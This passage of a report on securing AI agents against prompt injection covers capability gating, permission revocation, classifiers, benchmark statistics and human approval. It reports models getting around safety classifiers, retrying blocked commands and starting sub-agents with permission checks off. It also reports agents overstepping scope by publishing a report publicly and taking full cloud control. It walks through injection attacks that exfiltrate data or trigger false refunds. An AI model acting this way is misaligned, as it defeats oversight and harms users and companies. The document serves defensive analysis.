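Permissions that are narrow enough for an agent's whole job can still be too broad for what it is doing at a given moment. An agent that sometimes sends email does not need to send any while summarising a message from a stranger. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding tools from the agent until the task needs them and something trustworthy has authorised their use.

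Risk-Aware Causal Gating keeps a set of established facts, such as "the recipient is confirmed". Before each step, it plans a route to the goal and shows the model only the tools for the next step. It shows a risky tool only if the set already contains every fact the tool needs and every fact that authorises its use. If no trusted step can supply a missing authorisation, the system stops and requests help.

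The system also prefers safer routes. It scores each one, and the lowest score wins:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The company sets λ, the weight on risk, according to how cautious it wants to be. Suppose the agent could finish a task with one high-risk call or four low-risk ones. The high-risk route scores 1 + 4λ and the low-risk route scores 4, so the system takes the low-risk route whenever λ is above 0.75. At the default λ of 2, the scores are 9 and 4.

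For the support agent, `issue_refund` could stay hidden until the shop's warehouse system recorded a returned parcel. The false claim about order 4417 would no longer be enough, because a customer cannot write to the warehouse system. The protection depends on that separation, and in Iyer and Babu's own tests it failed when planted text could set the authorising facts. They acknowledge that it also ends once the tool appears. An injection could then still change the order number or the amount, so the shop would need its refund caps as well.

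Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, deals with permissions that outlast their purpose. A coding agent may need a file for one part of a task and keep access to it until the end. Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, takes the access back:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests.
2. It finds that it must also change a second file, and requests access.
3. The system checks a contract written for the task. The contract lists the second file as one the agent may request, so the system issues a temporary permission.
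4. The agent edits the file, the tests pass, and the system cancels the permission.
5. If a planted instruction later tells the agent to change the file again, the system refuses.

Only trusted events, such as the result of a test that the system itself ran, can end a permission or justify a new one. Model output stating that the task is finished is not a trusted event.

In ten runs, PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse expired access, while a version without revocation allowed all ten. This mainly confirms that the mechanism works as designed, since the other version had no means of refusing. PORTICO's effect on task completion is more informative. In 185 runs of coding tasks, many of which needed extra access, agents completed 161 under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. Someone also has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long that takes. Since the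 agent's context still holds whatever it has read, PORTICO protects a file from later changes better than from disclosure.

Agents can also acquire excess powers through skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a new job. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 published skills and found that 6,590, nearly one in ten, did more than some of their intended tasks required. One skill produced a report charting the user's working hours. It also told the agent to send that report, the computer's network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account.

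SkillScope generates tasks that a skill could plausibly perform, then checks whether each sensitive action is within the user's request and whether the task still succeeds without it. Deleting every excessive action left only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks working, because an action that is excessive for one task may be essential for another. SkillScope instead adds conditions on when the skill may perform the action. All 249 tasks then worked, and the number of cases with an excessive action fell from 472 to 54.

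These conditions are weaker than a sandbox or a payment cap because many are sentences in the skill's instructions that the model has to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes missed a condition when the surrounding text was complicated. A company could use SkillScope to find excessive actions, then block the most dangerous ones with a network rule or file boundary.

### Leaks within the limits

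An agent with narrow permissions can still leak anything it is allowed to read. In the Cowork demonstration, the user had deliberately shared the folder containing the property documents, and the stolen file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. Limiting the support agent to one customer's record per ticket would still leave that record exposed.

Caps also work better for money than for information. A shop can decide that it can afford to lose $100 to a false claim, and it may recover some of the money. It can't limit the harm from a leaked password or medical file in the same way, and it can't take the leak back. For data like this, capping the damage comes close to following Willison's advice to remove one of the three powers.

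### Isolation can hide an attack

Many companies monitor employees' computers with security software that checks for suspicious behaviour. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large companies, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor the agent. The virtual machine that confined the agent also kept the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but accepts that this is not the same as monitoring it live.

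Even complete logs may not reveal the attack. If a malicious document causes an agent to send data through a permitted channel, the log records a successful, authorised call. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

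A company can regain some view of what an agent does by recording activity at the proxies outside the sandbox. Anthropic's proxies can inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, so the company may be able to stop the attack before the agent makes the authorised call. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to the logs, so that an attacker who controls an agent cannot use it to erase the evidence.

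## The view that resistant models and automated checks can carry most of the load

Inspecting a tool's output stops an attack only if the inspection recognises it. Some people who build agents think that models and automated checks now recognise attacks reliably enough that companies can leave most agents' powers in place. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a July remark quoted by Willison (2026). The next month, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code. Cherny's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

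### The case for leaving the powers in place

Removing a power from an agent makes it less useful on every task that needs that power, although attacks reach only a few tasks. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, five of which contain an injection. If the shop takes away `read_customer_record`, its support agent becomes less useful to every honest customer with a question about an order. A check that stopped the five attacks and let the other tickets through would leave the agent far more useful.

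Most attacks may never reach the check. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of try to make the assistant send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most fail because the model refuses.

Automated checks can also catch mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two cases, neither involving an attacker, in which the check blocked Claude's action. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

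In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests. People who chose auto mode may already have been heavier users, so the check may not have caused the whole difference. The figure also compares auto mode with approving actions by hand, so it doesn't measure what a company loses by removing one of an agent's powers.

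### Training models against injections

Developers train models to resist injections by attacking them during training. They give the model a task, plant an instruction in something it reads, and reward it for finishing the task without obeying the planted instruction. The model has to finish the task to earn the reward because it could otherwise learn to ignore useful information in emails and web pages.

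A model can write many more of these attacks than people can, and OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, to do so. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the target responds and revises the prompt until it achieves a malicious goal, such as uploading private data to an outside server. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. It found that its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's attacks, then used those attacks to train GPT-5.6.

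According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the failure rate against indirect injections in its internal test fell again, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. But both the training and the test used GPT-Red, so the result mainly measures resistance to a familiar kind of attacker. Astra did less well on attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, where the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

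### Checking what comes in

An input classifier, like the guardrails that Willison distrusts, looks for injections in text before the agent reads it. Anthropic's version, which it calls a probe, checks web pages, files and other tool results in Claude Code. If a result looks suspicious, the software adds a warning to Claude's context before passing the result on. Claude still reads the planted text, so the defence depends on the model heeding the warning.

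Input classifiers work best when an attack looks different from ordinary text. OpenAI argues that these classifiers usually miss fully developed attacks, and compares detecting a convincing injection to detecting a lie.

### Checking what goes out

An action classifier instead examines the agent's next tool call before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode uses one alongside the probes. The classifier checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it would be destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. For example, it checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository, because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

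If the classifier blocks a call, Claude can look for a safer way to do the task or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, even when the user asks, such as sending secrets to an outside address. This addresses the weakness in Anthropic's February exercise, in which the user had pasted in the attacker's request. Unlike a network rule, though, a hard deny works only if the classifier recognises that the command sends out a secret.

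OpenAI's Safe Url is a narrower check, designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, for instance inside a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI also applies it to pages opened in its Atlas browser and to searches in Deep Research.

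Safe Url's main advantage over an input classifier is that it can work without determining whether an email was malicious. However, it would not stop a false refund or a deleted file, because neither sends private information anywhere. It would also need to detect information in unusual forms, such as the order in which an agent visits a series of harmless links, which is how Ayush Paul extracted a user's name from Claude.

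An action classifier would struggle with the support agent for a different reason. When a coding agent makes a call that departs from the user's request, the call is suspicious because the user is normally the person the agent should serve. The support agent takes its requests from customers, so paying the false claim about order 4417 would match the customer's request.

### Results with the checks switched on

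Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as they stood on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each ten times. In each scenario, a web page or tool result contained an injection that could lead to stolen data, fraud or similar harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the same was true of Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.

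The result is limited evidence about auto mode. With the checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The attacks were also optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test. Trajectory Labs therefore measured how well attacks developed against an older model work on newer ones, and an attacker who optimised attacks against Opus 5 might do better.

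OpenAI's results in the same test show more clearly what a check can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% of the time with its automated reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had updated the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the figures. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out any protections in the companies' browser extensions.

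The best evidence for auto mode comes from the browser test in the Opus 5 system card, which Anthropic published in July. Its staff ran attacks by professional testers ten times in each of 129 simulated environments:

| Model | Successful attempts without checks | Environments broken | Successful attempts in auto mode | Environments broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
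| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |

Nearly a third of the attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without auto mode's checks, but only one in 1,290 succeeded with them on. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a similar result in 110 environments, with an attack success rate of 2.64% without checks and zero in auto mode.

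Gray Swan's benchmark measures how well models resist prompt injection without checks designed to stop it. It reuses attacks that worked in public contests and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. On the July version, which had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, Anthropic reported attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rates were 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5 and 0.1% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

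Opus 5's rate could more than double without the model getting worse. The September tests also passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do when a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, but this made little difference for the two models where Anthropic compared the results. A company should read any such rate as a measure of how a model performs against a particular set of attacks.

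Attacks also succeed more often in some settings than in others. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.0% when it used tools that return text, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when it operated a computer through screenshots. The difference was much larger for Opus 4.6, released in February. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against it in a constrained coding environment, but attackers had a 57.1% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts in a graphical interface with safeguards on. A support agent that calls a few text tools is therefore easier to protect than one that clicks around a website.

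### What happens after many attempts

The formula for repeated attempts against a 99% filter also applies to models. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Anthropic reported a success rate of roughly 0.1% for a single attempt against Opus 4.7 and 5 to 6% after 100 attempts, which is below 9.5% even though the attacker could adapt.

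Other models show the same pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat and the rest from Anthropic:

| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
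| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula overestimates every time. Rounding could explain the gap for the smallest rates, but not for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula probably overestimates because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks work on 1% of attempts in a tenth of scenarios and never work in the rest. The average success rate is then 0.1%, the same as for Opus 4.7. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of having succeeded at least once in each vulnerable scenario and no chance elsewhere, which averages 6.3%.

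This is good news for companies overall but bad news for some of them. Each company runs a particular agent with its own tools and sources, not an average scenario, and an attacker can try the same agent repeatedly. If that agent belongs to the vulnerable tenth, the company's risk after 100 attempts is 63%, which the published average doesn't show.

Attackers can also spread their attempts across many companies. At a success rate of 0.1%, someone who sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 companies can expect about one success. Because many companies use the same model, successes may cluster, so that most emails fail everywhere but an occasional one works on hundreds of agents.

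### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the success rate per attempt, *p*, at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For the Trajectory Labs test of one model:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.4%

As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer: 3/720, or 0.42%. At a true rate of 0.4%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would still have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

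That calculation treats all 720 runs as independent, but ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack on the same model. If an attack fails the first time, it will probably fail the next nine times too. If the repeats add no information at all, the test has only 72 results and the limit rises to about 4%, so one in 25 scenarios of this kind could be vulnerable without the test revealing it. The correct limit is somewhere between the two. If we count only environments, the upper limits for the clean browser results are 2.3% for Opus 5 and 2.7% for Fable 5.1.

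Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test. A stronger attacker could exceed a 4% success rate, no matter how many times Trajectory Labs repeated its scenarios.

### Stronger attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested, despite the low attack success rates originally reported for them. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can adapt. The defences tested are older than auto mode, so their failure doesn't show that auto mode would fail.

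Anthropic's September results contain a direct example. Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It then built a stronger version by training for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded against each model, with and without probes:

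| Model, with extended reasoning | First attacker | First attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from under 3% to over 90% between the two tests, even though the scenarios were the same. With the probes on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

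Anthropic considers this attacker to have a far greater advantage than a real one, because it trained on the test scenarios and could make many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of a company's agent, and repeated attempts risk detection. This argument is strong for a private agent with unusual tools, but weaker for a product like Claude Code, since an attacker can open an account and practise on the same software the victim uses.

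Two further cautions apply to the table. The coding test used only the probes, so it doesn't show how often the stronger attacker would beat auto mode, which adds the action classifier. Also, many of the requests went to the older Opus 4.8 because the text set off Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier. All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's test were against that substitute, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks in those requests may have been easier to resist, since the requests that looked most like hacking went to Opus 4.8. But a customer of Fable 5.1 would get the same substitute and be exposed to its weaknesses.

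### Two checks are better than one, but by how much?

Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past the probes and the action classifier separately, because the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both.

Apollo Research, a company that studies AI safety, separately measured how often the action classifier missed attacks by inserting synthetic ones into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo ran part of the second test on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Of these, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

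Multiplying that 7% by the stronger Shade attacker's 18.21% success rate against Opus 5 with probes gives about 1.3%. This is a guess at best, because the two rates come from different tests and a convincing attack might deceive both layers. A planted instruction that looks like a routine setup step is hard for a probe to flag, and the action it requests may also look routine to the classifier. If attempts are independent, a 1.3% success rate per attempt gives a 73% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

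A check also works only if the agent accepts its decisions. In an OpenAI test, after a refusal from the automated reviewer in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's work, it found that Fable 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers, and very rarely started sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An attacker who gained control of an agent would have a reason to seek the same behaviour. A company can guard against this by running the check where the agent can't change the check's settings.

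Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the outside researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a small number of runs in August 2026. Willison agreed with him that unattended agents need a sandbox and restricted network access.

### FrontierBreach

In November 2026, PromptArmor, the security company behind the Cowork demonstration, published *FrontierBreach*, which ranks models by how often attacks on them succeed during office work. It takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks based on ones the company's researchers have found in real products. In one task, an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

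| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if models look vulnerable, and it designed the benchmark to find attacks that still work on leading models. The results are labelled "k=5", which usually means five attempts per case, so they should not be compared with single-attempt rates. The results rank models at medium effort, and a complete product may have further checks.

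Even so, a company looking for a resistant model might choose differently depending on which test it used. In September, Anthropic reported that its models were substantially more robust than all other leading models on Gray Swan's benchmark. PromptArmor's ranking put two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude, although Astra's lead is within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, which is several months older.

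The size of the differences between models matters more than their order. Among 21 models in the original ranking, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases on average. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 are 58 points apart, even though they come from the same developer. An agent that relies on its model's resistance can therefore become much less safe if the company switches to a cheaper model. A company that leaves all three powers in place needs to repeat its security tests whenever the model changes, including when a supplier routes some requests to an older one.

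### When a low rate is enough

The companies that make these defences don't recommend relying on them alone. Anthropic wrote in May that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", and it advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode. In December 2025, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). At the time, its own automated attacker could lead a browser agent through harmful tasks lasting hundreds of steps, but OpenAI expected faster testing and repair to keep reducing the risk.

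Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much damage a successful attack could do. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time and the shop caps its total loss from refunds at $100, taking refunds away from the agent would probably cost more in staff time than it would save. But if the same attack could copy 50,000 customer records, a single success would be a serious breach.

The case for relying on models and checks is therefore strongest where the company has already limited the damage an attack can do. It supports using them for agents with fewer powers much more strongly than it supports giving an agent all three powers without other limits.

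### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most useful test would let skilled attackers target the complete product with every check switched on and revise their attacks after each failure. Someone other than the supplier should pay for it and publish the results whatever they are. The Trajectory Labs test used new scenarios, but its attacks were optimised against an older model. The stronger Shade attacker could learn, but Anthropic reported its results without the action classifier. Running that attacker against auto mode on scenarios it had never seen would be more informative than either test.

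Testers also need more distinct scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is vulnerable, they would have to try about 3,000 and see no attack succeed. Running the same 72 scenarios more times can't establish this. Before a company applies an average failure rate to its own agents, it needs results for each scenario to see whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of agent.

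A public bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, would bring in methods the testers hadn't considered. By July, Anthropic had reported results from such a programme for earlier models and was still setting one up for Opus 5. The most useful figures would be how many people tried, how long they spent and how many attempts they needed.

Records from real use would help test this view if suppliers published attempted attacks as well as successful ones. A year without a known theft could mean that the checks worked, that few people attacked, or that nobody noticed the thefts. If outside investigators could search the records for missed attacks and found almost none among many serious attempts, the case for removing agents' powers would be much weaker. But if attackers who can practise on the product keep getting through, a low average rate of successful attacks won't protect the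 companies they target.

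## Whether a person's approval can replace a removed power

Under an exception in Meta's Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three powers may keep them if a person, or "another reliable means of validation", approves what it does. If people reliably refuse harmful requests, a company can leave the support agent's tools unchanged and add an Approve button. Otherwise, an attacker has much the same opportunity as before.

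Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that asking a person can be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background. In October 2025, it still preferred human approval and ordinary software limits to automated oversight. Anthropic has since moved toward automated oversight with auto mode, the automated check in Claude Code, and its argument for auto mode depends heavily on how badly people perform when asked to approve actions.

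### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

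In this test, having a person also review the commands that auto mode allowed would have added almost no protection. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those.

The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than employees would be, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. The test covered only one kind of approval, a prompt that interrupts programming work, and its result may not apply to a manager who approves three refunds a day. Another limitation is that Anthropic sells the product that did best in the test.

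A check can score well by blocking nearly everything, and the published comparison wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't include harmless commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Anthropic estimate from real use, which suggests that auto mode does not block this indiscriminately. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped.

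Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that auto mode would have allowed 11% of dangerous commands.

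### What approval rates can show

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. High approval rates aren't by themselves evidence of careless review, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, but they do seem to read them.

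Many users also set their agents to skip some or all approval requests. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

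Anthropic reduced the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84% when it added a sandbox. A fixed boundary can therefore replace most requests for approval, but this figure doesn't measure whether users judged the remaining requests any better.

### Independent studies

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language. People who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

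Even that figure may understate how well people blocked overreach, because most of this group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach but many users would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68% of overreaching actions. However, the study had no attacker trying to make an action look legitimate, and the session was probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

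In Yan's other two groups, asking people less often didn't stop them from approving overreach. In one group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. People approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. In the other group, people wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

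Code review provides evidence that people habituate over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

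But the agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, found that the comments had not become less specific or less useful by four standard measures. A rising approval rate is a reason to check the reviewers' work, but it doesn't establish that they have stopped paying attention.

Yan's result and Anthropic's may differ partly because reviewers met harmful requests at different rates. In Yan's study, 39% of the actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. In a shop where one ticket in 2,000 is malicious, reviewers would rarely see an attack. None of these studies tested people under such conditions, and studies with many harmful requests probably overstate how often reviewers there would catch one.

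### Approving a tool or approving a call

Even an attentive reviewer's approval can cover too much. Dongol shows this with an agent that answers Alice's email. On each turn, the agent reads a message, Alice approves a reply and the agent sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data that Alice never intends to send.

Suppose Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains:

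1. The agent reads an email from an attacker that tells it to send the private data.
2. Alice approves a harmless reply.
3. The model obeys the attacker before the reply goes out, and uses Alice's permission to send the private data.
4. The monitor refuses Alice's own reply, because the agent has already used the permission.

Now suppose the approval covers only the exact call, including the recipient and full text. The monitor refuses the attacker's call because it doesn't match, and Alice's reply goes out. Dongol proves that, for injected attempts to send a message, an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing extra. The proof assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions.

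An attacker who can also see when messages arrive may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, because if it is, the injected call matches the approval and goes out one step early. A reply will hardly ever match a long document, but it could match a short code if the attacker persuaded Alice to send guesses back. Sending approved messages at fixed times would hide the difference in timing.

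Many users chose "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop, which gives a tool approval that doesn't expire. A company should instead require a person to approve each call, and the software should ask again if any detail of the call changes after approval.

For tools that run commands, approving the exact text still isn't enough. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* gives the example of `npm run build`, a routine command that runs whatever commands the project's files specify. An agent that can edit those files could change them first, then ask for approval of a command the user has seen many times. The user would also have to check the contents of the files, which few people could do, so a sandbox is more practical.

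Dongol's proof also assumes that Alice's judgement is sound. If an attacker tricks her into approving a reply that contains the private data, the monitor will send it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A request can be harmful even when every detail in it looks correct. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent fill `report.csv` with line-by-line invoice data. The agent later asks for approval to email that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all expected, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the approval prompt shows how the agent made the file.

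Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
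| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last change, which only reorganised that information, may not have affected harmful approvals, because the 95% interval ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. It also gave no advantage when the harm depended on several earlier steps.

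According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. This format is close to that of the worst prompts in the table.

The information a person uses to approve an action must come from software that records what the agent did, because an attacker who controls the agent can also control its explanations. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and technical experts sometimes did worse than other participants.

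Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitoring software to block such requests automatically. In 120 malicious runs with a small model, harmful outcomes fell from 52 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. These runs used different scenarios and no human reviewers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a company should let software decide whenever the company can state the rule clearly.

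### Using approvals for the support agent

The shop should start with fixed limits. It can restrict `send_reply` to the customer's verified address and cap refunds in the payment system, so that nobody has to approve an ordinary reply or a small refund. At 33 seconds each, approvals for 10,000 tickets a month would take 92 hours, while approvals for only 200 large refunds would take less than two.

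For each large refund, the approval prompt should show the order, the amount and the account that will receive the money. It should also show the shop's own records on the claim, such as whether the warehouse has received a returned parcel, because the approver can't tell from the customer's message alone whether the television was broken.

The reviewer must also be able to judge the request. A support manager can assess a refund but probably not a shell command. That is why Anthropic gave Cowork, its agent for office work, a fixed boundary.

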